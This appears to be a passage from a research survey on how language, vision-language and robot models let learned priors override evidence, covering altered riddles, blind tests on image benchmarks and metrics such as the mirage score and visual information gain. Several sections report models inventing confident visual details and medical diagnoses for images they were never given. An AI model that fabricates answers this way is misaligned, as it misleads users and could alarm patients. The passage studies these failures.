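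A later model's written reasoning shows one way a prior can interfere. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly, but its reasoning repeatedly treated the result as a possible mistake because it "does not make sense in English". Such doubt can catch decoding mistakes when the message should be English, but it is harmful when the correct answer is nonsense. McCoy and colleagues suggest that running code could help, since a program applies the same shift whatever the words are.

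### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

A small change to a well-known puzzle makes a good conflict item because the remembered solution no longer fits. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday is three days after Friday.

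Nine language models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly, but only 50.7% of the altered versions. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions, they supplied a trick the question did not need.

To test whether memorisation was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that had memorised a riddle better were more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence for a learned prior, since poor reasoning alone would lower accuracy on both.

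One could object that models are right to expect a trick, because questions of this form nearly always have one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether the particular question needed one. The reply is convincing for the cowboy who leaves on Monday, where nothing needs explaining. However, asking how something is "possible" implies that there is a puzzle, so the wording is not entirely neutral.

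People showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the original riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. This comparison provides little evidence about how well people resist a remembered answer, because few participants knew the riddles and the researchers excluded the answers of those who did.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually answered the altered riddles without a trick, while each of the other eight models gave a trick answer to more than a third of them. The tests did not use the models' extended reasoning modes, so the results may understate what the models can do.

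Other tests suggest that reasoning usually helps with altered puzzles but does not eliminate errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, often because they recited the standard solution. Prompting the models to think in a structured way improved their accuracy on the variants, but it remained lower than on the originals.

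Reasoning can also lead a model away from the evidence. In the rabbit puzzle that produces the Fibonacci numbers, each pair of rabbits keeps producing new pairs. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) changed the puzzle so that the first pair is "permanently infertile" and the population never grows. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning in its reasoning, but dismissed it as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile and returned to the Fibonacci solution. This is an unusually clear utilisation failure, because the decisive words appeared in the model's reasoning and its answer still didn't use them.

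Such examples cannot show how common the failure is. People creating the puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) were told to keep trying until large models gave the original solution to the altered puzzle. In one of the resulting puzzles, the solver must find the counterfeit coin among 12 coins that are all counterfeit. Puzzles selected this way are useful for studying the error, but models will fail on them more often than on randomly altered puzzles.

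### Do robot policies need their instructions?

A robot *policy* is a program that chooses a robot's movements based on sensor data. Many newer policies are *vision-language-action models*, which use a VLM to process camera images and a written instruction, and output movements. These models can neglect the instruction.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a policy on images alone and compared it with one that also received instructions. They did this to motivate a new training method, but the comparison is informative in itself. These are the success rates on several sets of simulated tasks:

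| Test | Trained on images alone | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| SimplerEnv | near 0% | 55.2% |

In LIBERO Spatial, Object and Long, each scene has only one task, so a policy can identify the task from the image alone. RoboCasa is similar, because its test scenes and tasks closely resemble the training data. In LIBERO Goal, several tasks can share the same bowls, stove and drawer, so a policy without instructions has to guess. SimplerEnv tests policies in scenes that look different from those in training.

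The policy in the first column never received instructions, so its success shows that some tests don't require them. It doesn't show that policies trained with instructions ignore them, although Lian and colleagues conclude that standard policies often do. A policy trained with instructions scored 97.4% on LIBERO Goal, which shows that it can use them when it needs them to identify the task.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies trained with instructions. One task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot made almost the same movements. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked that up.

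The missing bottle is better evidence of a prior than the nonsense instruction. The task does not define what a policy should do with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the scene may have been enough to identify the usual task. But an image without the bottle clearly shows that there is nothing to grasp. Here the policy neglected part of the image as well as the language, and the prior was a familiar motion rather than a fact or a sentence. Zhou and colleagues present these cases as individual examples, which do not show how often policies behave this way.

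Three robot policies succeeded on more than 90% of the standard LIBERO tasks, but their success rates often fell to zero when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. The newest policy, pi0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on LIBERO Goal after objects were moved. The arm often went to a moved object's old position, which suggests a memorised movement rather than just a lack of skill.

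These failures are consistent with the high score on LIBERO Goal. A policy may use the instruction to choose among movements it has learned, without being able to adapt them to a new position or combine them for a new task. For example, one policy could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but failed when given a single instruction to do both.

A robot policy can also neglect some of its cameras. In *MaskVLA*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that a policy with one overhead camera and two wrist cameras relied mainly on the overhead view. Their evidence includes heatmaps of the image regions that most affected the policy. These suggest a preference for the overhead view but do not establish that the wrist cameras had no effect.

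### What the failures share and where they differ

In many of these errors, the model produces a familiar output because the evidence against it has too little influence. Ordinary test inputs, such as pictures of normal peacocks, can hide the problem because the familiar output is correct for them. Similarly, a robot policy that repeats a memorised motion looks competent as long as the bottle stays in the same place.

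The priors are quite different. In text-only language models, altered puzzles and edited documents evoke a particular answer, much as a picture of a peacock evokes "two" when a model is asked to count its legs. A translation system more often falls back on general expectations about fluent text, as speech recognisers can. A robot policy may have learned which movement goes with a scene.

Either language or vision can be the stronger influence, depending on the system. VLMs often give the usual answer even when the image contradicts it, whereas a robot policy may act on the image and ignore the instruction. The robot results suggest that a model can easily come to ignore an input, whether text or image, if another input was enough for the task in training.

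The models also fail at different points in processing the evidence. The reasoning model had read that the rabbits were infertile, GPT-4 probably never decoded some of its messages, and the translation encoder may have lost the meaning of a misspelled sentence.

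## Can a model score well on image questions without looking at the image?

A model can score well on many image questions without seeing the image, because the wording of a question and general knowledge often make the answer predictable. Researchers measure this with a *blind test*, in which the model gets the question but not the image. A high blind score shows that a benchmark is guessable, but the model may still use images when it has them.

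### How VQA v2 made guessing harder

The first large dataset for visual question answering (VQA) consisted of questions people had written about MSCOCO photographs. Many of the questions had predictable answers. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report that "tennis" was right for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". A program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would have scored 87% on those questions. The people who wrote the questions could see the photographs, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless the photograph showed one.

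Goyal and colleagues built a second version, VQA v2, to make guessing less useful. For each question, they showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. A model that can't see the photographs cannot tell the two cases apart, so its accuracy on such pairs cannot exceed 50%. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already done something similar for yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes.

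The pairing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. A question about the colour of a banana, for example, needed a photograph of a banana that was not yellow. The questions with the strongest priors were therefore among the hardest to balance. For about 9% of questions, the new photograph turned out to have the same answer as the old one.

A model that received only the question scored 48.2% on the original data and 41.4% on the balanced data. Models that also received the image lost about as much. The best of them, MCB, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, so its lead over the question-only model stayed at 12 to 13 points. Goyal and colleagues take these losses as evidence that the models had exploited language priors. The steady lead suggests that MCB gained about as much from the images as before, and that the balanced data mainly removed points that any model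 could get by guessing from the question.

Training on the balanced pairs made one model, HieCoAtt, more responsive to the image. It gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%, and got both right in 17.7%, up from 13.5%.

Pairing doesn't remove shortcuts that involve the image. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) found that VQA models also use shortcuts that combine cues from the question and the image. For example, a model might answer "tennis" whenever the question mentions sport and the picture contains a racket. It would do badly on a blind test because it needs to see the racket, but it still wouldn't be working out what the people in the picture are doing.

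### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Newer models often answer questions about images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" and sent them to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without any images or any warning that the image was missing. All of the models described visual details with no sign of doubt, in over 60% of cases on average. The researchers call this a *mirage*.

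The details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

Instructing models to rely on the visual evidence made the problem worse, and most then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps detected missing images more often than the same models did when the researchers accessed them directly. But this advantage disappeared when the researchers stated in the prompt that it had one attachment.

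Asadi and colleagues used a similar false statement when they asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. The model often answered "normal" and sometimes gave no diagnosis, but overall it named diseases more often. These included heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could cause alarm.

Mirages come from priors, but they don't count as prior dominance because there is no image to contradict them. They are more like the sentences that speech recognisers produce from silent recordings.

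Answering a question despite a wrong image is closer to prior dominance than answering with no image, because the model has evidence that the image doesn't match the question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions paired with either a blank image or an image from another question. Before any special training, the models answered as if they had the right image in 45% to 88% of cases.

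### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The figure varied from 60% to 99% between benchmarks and was highest on medical ones. The researchers call this ratio the *mirage score*:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

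The mirage score can be misleading because it doesn't correct for random guessing. Suppose a model answers 75% of four-option questions correctly with images and 50% without. Its mirage score is 50 ÷ 75, or 67%. Random guessing without images would get 25% right, and 25 ÷ 75 is 33%, so chance accounts for half of the score. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives (50 − 25) ÷ (75 − 25), or 50%.

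The mirage score also rises when a model does badly with images. A model that gets 30% right with images and 25% without has a mirage score of 83%, even though its blind answers are no better than random guessing.

The effect remains substantial after allowing for chance. MMMU-Pro consists of four-option questions on academic subjects, and its developers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. GPT-5.1 still got 47.9% right without images, compared with 76.0% with them. Its mirage score, which is the first accuracy as a percentage of the second, was 63%, or 45% after subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both accuracies.

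In Asadi and colleagues' counts, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in all but two cases, although they write that it did so for every model on every benchmark. Both exceptions are for Gemini 3 Pro. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

A model can sometimes legitimately answer an image question without the image, because the text also contains evidence. Medical questions often describe the patient, and a doctor would use that description too. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested GPT-5 on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that combine a short case description with images. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. The lower score reflects evidence in the descriptions, not only learned priors.

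Models answering without an image may do worse when they are told that it is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects and better in only 5. The researchers suggest that a model that answers as if it had the image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess.

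That explanation is uncertain, because the experiment covered only one model and the new instruction also asked it to write out its reasons. The result still matters because benchmark developers often look for guessable questions by asking a model to guess, and they may miss some.

### How a text-only model beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions without the X-rays. On a separate test set, the model beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training.

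The comparison favoured the text-only model, which had been trained on questions written the same way as the test questions. Those questions evidently contain patterns that predict the answers. The result is weak evidence of how well anyone reads X-rays.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes checking benchmarks before release by repeatedly training a blind model on the text of some of the questions and testing it on the rest. This training raised a small language model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which both use templates to generate questions.

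The same training added little on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images. A benchmark can therefore be guessable because its questions follow a pattern or because models have already learned a lot about the subject.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark. They give every model the test without images, drop each question that any of the models answers correctly, and compare the models with images on the rest. As an optional extra step, they suggest training a text-only model and dropping the questions it gets right too. They tried the basic version on three models. The table shows accuracy with images before and after cleaning:

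| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions, but probably removed many of them because a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models guessed at random among four options, all three would miss a given question only 42% of the time (0.75³). B-Clean would therefore remove 58% of the questions even if no model could beat chance without the image.

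The remaining questions are also unusual because every model answered them wrong without the image, which makes them similar to conflict items. A model that ignored the images and repeated those answers would score 0%, so the scores of 67% to 73% on MMMU-Pro are good evidence that these models use images.

On MicroVQA, which uses microscope images, the scores after cleaning were close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models stuck to the answers they would give without the images or were unable to interpret the images.

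The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues note that the new scores are meaningful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, since a different set of models would remove different questions.

### Questions that models could not guess

Some benchmarks have questions that are almost impossible to answer by guessing. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images and their original questions from 21 benchmarks. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image, three based on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and one based on the image alone. Because the images stay the same, differences in accuracy must come from the questions.

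Six small models with public weights scored 40% to 69% on the original questions and 10% to 42% on those written from the image alone. Without the images, they scored 1% to 9% on every version. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, fell from 69.3% to 8.7% on the original questions.

This does not contradict the *Mirage* results. Singla and colleagues did not run the blind test on the commercial models, which may have more knowledge and guess better. A separate language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, so lucky guesses were probably less likely than on a multiple-choice test. Some models may also have declined to answer without an image, which would count as an error.

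Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied for the hardest questions, which it wrote from the image alone. Low accuracy on those questions may therefore reflect how hard the images are to interpret as much as any reliance on priors.

Running the same models on several benchmarks gives a fairer comparison. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tested eight models with public weights on nine benchmarks. These are the average accuracies on five of them:

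| Benchmark | Task | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Describe a marked region | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| CountBench | Count objects | 78.6% | 9.5% |
| InfoVQA | Read an infographic | 66.0% | 16.9% |
| CLEVR | Answer questions about simple shapes | 88.8% | 38.2% |
| MMMU | Answer academic questions | 46.5% | 42.7% |

The same eight models appear to need the images for nearly everything on RefCOCO and for almost nothing on MMMU. How well a model can guess without the image therefore depends largely on the benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar range across ten kinds of image, from medical scans to documents, with accuracy rising by 1.2 to 77.3 points when the image was added.

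Whether images help also depends on the model. On MMMU, all three InternVL3.5 models did worse with the images than without them, while the Qwen3-VL models did better with them. Across the nine benchmarks, larger models relied on images for a slightly smaller share of their correct answers. Fu and colleagues suggest that larger language models can answer more questions from what they learned in training.

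### Why a high blind score does not show that a model ignores images

A blind test shows what a model answers without the image. When the model has the image, it could reach the same answer by looking, for example by counting the legs of an ordinary peacock.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right without images and 75 with them. If its answers don't vary by chance, the images must have changed at least 25 answers from wrong to right. We can't tell from these scores whether the model also used the images for the 50 questions it could already answer. For the same reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats a comparison of answers with and without the image as only an indirect sign that a model is not using the image. Radiologists scored lower on ReXVQA than a model that saw no images, though they presumably did look at the X-rays.

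A low blind score doesn't prove that a model relies on the image, either. On the altered animals in VLMBias, a blind model that gave the usual number of legs would score 0%, and its mirage score would also be 0%, which looks like complete dependence on the image. Yet models shown those pictures still nearly always gave the usual number. The mirage score can therefore be lowest when priors most strongly override the image.

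### What happens when only part of the image is missing

Researchers can learn more about how a model uses an image by removing some of the image information. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted image tokens before they reached the language model. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, deleting 75% of the tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model. Two larger models scored slightly higher with 25% of the image tokens deleted than with all of them present.

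With no image, the seven models tested scored between 50% and 57% on POPE, where guessing gives 50%, so these models were not answering from language alone. A more likely explanation is that image tokens are redundant. A chair usually covers many patches, and the encoder mixes information between patches, so when some tokens are removed, the rest can still represent the chair. POPE seems to require some information from the image, but not much detail.

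Lan and colleagues also blacked out 75% of each picture, and accuracy on POPE was still 76% to 81%. They then tested only questions about objects that were present. The models answered "yes" to 93% to 99% of these when the pictures were intact, and to 67% to 94% when the exact shape of the object was blacked out. A silhouette can be enough to identify an object, however, and covering a whole rectangle around it lowered the rate to between 44% and 84%.

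Replacing the object is a better test of prior dominance, because the picture then shows something else. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, although the correct answer was "no". The rest of the scene may have suggested the original object. But some pictures may have contained a second object of the same kind.

When Lan and colleagues removed the image and added "unknown" as an answer option, six of seven models never chose it. But Gemma-3-12B and the largest Qwen3 model chose it about 80% of the time when heavy noise obscured the image, so they could evidently detect an unreadable image but not a missing one.

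In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three small models on twelve benchmarks at seven increasing levels of image blur. At the strongest level, the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. They counted an answer as surviving the blur only if it stayed the same at every level.

Averaged over the benchmarks, 29% to 48% of answers survived, depending on the model. On RePOPE, the version of POPE with corrected labels, about half did. Overall accuracy there fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the surviving answers were still 93.3% correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many answers credited on benchmarks don't depend on the details blurring removes.

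A simpler explanation for the RePOPE result is that the model identifies objects well in clear pictures but answers "no" whenever it can't make out the object. All its original "no" answers, roughly half of the total, would then stay the same after blurring and be just as accurate as before. Neuhaus and Hein's reported label corrections imply that answering "no" to every question would score about 57% on RePOPE, almost exactly the accuracy at the strongest blur.

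Zhou and colleagues used seven levels to try to rule out coincidence. A model that guessed "yes" or "no" at random would match its original answer at all seven levels only once in 128 cases. But a model with a default answer does not guess independently at each level, so seven matching answers are much less surprising. The researchers accept that an unchanged answer can be justified if enough of the image remains, as it may at the weaker levels.

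In the blind test, which gave the three models only the text, they scored 34% to 38% over all twelve benchmarks, compared with 55% to 68% with clear images. At the strongest blur they scored 34% to 37%, so images that blurred did not improve accuracy over text alone.

Wrong answers that survive blurring are more informative, because the clear image should have ruled them out. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" when asked what some cows were eating, although the correct answer was "grains". It gave the same answer at every level of blur, while its explanation shifted from what the picture showed to what cows usually eat.

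## How can reliance on the input be measured?

Researchers measure how much a model relies on an input by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. Removing the input shows whether the answer depends on it, and altering only the part that the question is about shows whether the answer depends on that part. Replacing the input with one that conflicts with the model's prior tests most directly whether the prior dominates, because the prior and the evidence then favour different answers.

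When a model is asked how many legs an ordinary peacock in a picture has, a blind test, which withholds the picture, can show only that "two" is guessable. If the model answers "three" for a picture of a peacock with three legs, the picture has overridden the prior. If it answers "two", the prior probably determined the answer, although the model may not have perceived the third leg at all.

Researchers can also blur the legs in the image of the ordinary peacock. If the model's answer changes, it was using the legs. If the answer is still "two", the result is hard to interpret, because "two" is also the best guess for a peacock with blurred legs.

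### When a changed answer is misleading

A model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to what the image shows. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues tested VLMs as controllers for simulated vehicles in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (2026). They gave each model the same instructions with the real camera frame, the same frame again, a grey image, random noise, frames from other moments or scenes, a mirror image, and no image.

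Giving a model the same frame twice measures how often its output changes when the input does not. One model chose a different action 79% of the time in this test and 77% of the time when a grey image replaced the real one, so the grey image had no measurable effect. Without the repeated frames, the 77% would have looked like heavy reliance on the camera.

Another model seemed to depend on the image because it gave unusable output for 54 of 144 grey frames, compared with 1 of 144 real frames. But when it did name an action for a grey frame, its choices were no different from those it made with real frames.

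Mirroring the image is a more specific test. Flipping a top-down view of the road swaps left and right, so a model that uses the image should also swap left and right in its steering decisions. The best of six VLMs did so in only 13% of the cases the researchers could check. Two of the six were nevertheless good at judging whether the vehicle ahead was too close, so a model can evidently use one property of an image and neglect another.

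Success at the task would not have shown whether a model relied on its input. In simulated drives, a program that used no images and always slowed down crashed 3% of the time, while a scripted controller that knew where every vehicle was crashed 38% of the time.

Removing an image also creates an unusual input that a model may detect. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested nine VLMs on 1,000 questions with the pictures replaced by black ones. It checked whether statements such as "The image is completely black" became more probable, how much the model's output probabilities changed, and whether the model still answered the question.

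The models refused to answer or pointed out the problem in 47.8% of cases. In 28.1%, the black image registered and changed the probabilities, but the model made up an answer anyway. In 18.6%, it registered but had little effect on the probabilities, and in 5.6% it did not register. The 18.6% figure depends partly on the researchers' cut-off, which they set near the lowest quarter of all scores.

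When the image is removed, a model may refuse to answer. A refusal is very different from an ordinary answer, so it counts as a large change in the output, even though it may show only that the model detected that the image was missing.

### Testing a model against its own prior

The bias rate on VLMBias uses the same expected wrong answer for every model. This is reasonable for a question like how many legs a peacock has, but models do not always share a prior. *Seeing is Believing* found that six models agreed less than 80% of the time when they answered questions without the images. It also found that models could correctly answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks of this kind without the image.

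These correct answers can arise in several ways. A model may have no firm expectation and guess correctly. For example, Qwen3-VL-2B gave each of four possible dates for the spring equinox a probability between 21% and 28%. The question may also give a hint, for instance by asking what is "unusual" about a rose's colour. Or the model may already expect the unusual answer, as when Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured pink as the colour of a dolphin. A picture of a pink dolphin is not a conflict item for that model, so a correct answer is no evidence that it can resist a prior.

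ViSiP-Bench, introduced in *Seeing is Believing*, therefore measures each model's prior separately. The benchmark has 4,500 questions about pictures of unusual but possible things, such as a square watermelon. Claude Opus 4.7 listed 1,200 common expectations and suggested three exceptions to each. The researchers looked for photographs of these exceptions and used image generators when they could not find enough. One picture shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most models answered 114, the correct total.

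Each question has four options. Reviewers kept a question only if the picture clearly supported one answer and the wording did not hint at anything unusual.

Each model answers every question twice, once without the picture and once with it. The prompt is the same both times and tells the model to guess if it cannot see an image. The researchers treat the answer without the picture as the model's prior answer, and exclude the question if that answer is already correct. They then calculate two rates from the remaining questions:

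prior adherence rate = answers that repeat the prior answer ÷ remaining questions

filtered accuracy = correct answers ÷ remaining questions

For example, GPT-5.5 answered 39 questions correctly without the picture, which left 4,461. With the picture, it repeated its prior answer on 26.0% of these, answered 69.9% correctly and chose a different wrong answer on the other 4.1%.

The number of excluded questions ranged from 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 381 for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model. Random guessing would get about 1,125 questions right, so the correct answers to nearly all the questions go against the models' priors. ViSiP-Bench is therefore a good source of conflict items, but for the same reason, excluding questions has little effect on its scores. Exclusion would matter more on benchmarks that are easier to guess.

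The answer a model gives without an image may also differ from the prior that influences its answer with an image. As described in the previous section, GPT-5.1 did worse on image questions when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess.

### How far the image moves the answer

The adherence rate and filtered accuracy record only which answer the model chose. *Visual information gain* (VIG) measures how much the image changes the odds of the correct answer:

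VIG = ln(odds with the image) − ln(odds without the image)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers add a tiny constant to the numerator and denominator of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so that the result stays finite when the probability p is 0 or 1.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 5% without the image and 60% with it. The log-odds rise from ln(5/95) = −2.94 to ln(60/40) = 0.41, so VIG is about 3.35.

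If the probability rises only to 40%, the second logarithm is −0.41 and VIG is about 2.54. The model will answer incorrectly if its prior answer still has a probability of 55%. This would count as a failure in the adherence rate, even though the image made the odds of the correct answer almost 13 times as high.

VIG has a simple meaning for a model that follows Bayes' rule, which becomes a sum when written in logarithms:

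ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln(likelihood ratio)

If the model's odds without the image are its prior odds, and its odds with the image are its posterior odds, then:

VIG = ln(posterior odds) − ln(prior odds) = ln(likelihood ratio)

VIG then measures the strength of the evidence, regardless of how strongly the model expected a different answer. (With more than two options, the likelihood ratio also depends somewhat on how the model divides its prior probability among the wrong ones.)

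This helps to separate some of the faults described in the first section. A sharp photograph of a three-legged bird, with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, should produce a VIG of 9.2. If a model has an exaggerated prior of a million to one against a third leg but gives the photograph full weight, its VIG is also 9.2, even though it still answers "two". If the encoder loses enough detail, or the decoder gives the evidence half its proper weight, VIG falls to 4.6. A low VIG therefore suggests that the evidence had too little effect, but it doesn't show whether the model lost the evidence or underweighted it.

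Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for real photographs, so it is hard to say what VIG a model should have. Computing VIG also requires the model's token probabilities, which the researchers could not get for the commercial models.

Average VIG can also be misleading, because VIG keeps rising after the answer is settled. Raising the answer's probability from 60% to 99.99% adds 8.8 without changing the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average VIG of 10.6, above the 3.35 in the example, but it answered only 51.3% of the remaining questions correctly.

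### Do larger models rely less on their priors?

The table gives the results for all 24 models, with each family's models in order of size:

| Model or family (sizes in billions of parameters) | Prior adherence rate | Filtered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision (0.5, 7, 72) | 72.1%, 67.1%, 59.5% | 21.5%, 25.4%, 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3, 7, 32, 72) | 63.2%, 55.4%, 42.8%, 37.0% | 28.8%, 34.5%, 48.9%, 54.9% |
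| Qwen3-VL (2, 4, 8) | 59.4%, 51.1%, 42.7% | 33.9%, 40.5%, 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 (2, 9, 27) | 55.6%, 51.2%, 39.3% | 34.2%, 39.4%, 54.9% |
| InternVL3 (2, 14, 38, 78) | 62.8%, 48.4%, 36.8%, 37.0% | 30.7%, 41.3%, 56.5%, 61.3% |
| InternVL3.5 (2, 8, 14, 38) | 51.5%, 47.2%, 38.6%, 30.0% | 42.9%, 44.6%, 53.2%, 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% |

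*Seeing is Believing* concludes that adherence to priors does not improve with scale, but its results mostly contradict this. Within the six model families, adherence fell in 14 of the 15 steps from one model to the next larger one. The exception is the step from 38 to 78 billion parameters in InternVL3, where it rose by 0.15 points. Even there, accuracy rose by almost five points because the larger model made fewer errors of other kinds.

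The paper also says that larger models had no consistent advantage in some categories of question. Yet its figures for the six categories, which include physical properties and customs, show adherence falling as models get larger in every category and model family. These figures may be unreliable, because they don't match the overall results. For GPT-5.5, the category figures average 19%, well below its overall rate of 26.0%.

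The results do support the weaker claim that greater size has not solved the problem. In the paper, larger models had more answers with a high VIG but not fewer with a low one, so the image still had little effect on some questions. Training probably matters as well as size, since Qwen3.5-9B repeated its prior answer more often than the slightly smaller and older Qwen3-VL-8B. The benchmark has no results for the strongest models of late 2026.

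On the remaining questions, 81% to 95% of each model's wrong answers repeated its prior answer, compared with an expected one third if it had chosen among the three wrong options at random. But a model that fails to perceive the unusual detail will also tend to give its prior answer, so a high adherence rate is not evidence of utilisation failure in particular.

### Making one source harder to read

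Most conflict tests use a clear input, so they cannot show whether a model adjusts when the evidence gets weaker. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) paired a picture with a conflicting text and gradually damaged one of them. In some tests, the picture and text gave different arithmetic problems; in others, a written report contradicted a chart.

They measured a model's preference by comparing the probabilities of the two answers:

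margin = average log-probability per token of the text's answer − average log-probability per token of the picture's answer

A positive margin favours the text. As one source gets harder to read, the margin should move toward the other.

On the arithmetic problems, five of six models moved further from damaged text than from damaged pictures. On the charts, all six moved further from damaged pictures. This reversal remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy when the model had only that source. So a single score for a model's reliance on images could be wrong for a different task.

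Both sources are evidence, so this experiment compares the weight of two inputs and does not measure a learned prior. It also shows that probabilities don't always predict what the model writes. On the arithmetic problems, when the model's written answer clearly matched one source, the margin favoured that answer only 75.4% of the time. One likely reason is that the margin leaves out any reasoning the model writes before its answer.

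### Blurring the part that matters

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measures whether a model's answer depends on the part of a picture that the question is about. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", a program picks out the word "spoon", uses an object detector to find the matching region, and blurs it. The *Visual Sensitivity Index* (VSI) is the difference between the model's next-token probabilities with the clear picture (P) and those with the blurred region (Q):

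VSI = sum over tokens of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much a model's output probabilities change when its input changes. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same and increases as they differ more. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) uses a related "persuasion score" to measure how much a passage changes a text-only model's answers.

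Suppose blurring the region lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80% and raises that of "no" from 10% to 20%. VSI is then 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.04. Zhang treats values below 0.05 as insensitive, so this case would qualify even though the odds of "yes" have fallen from 9:1 to 4:1.

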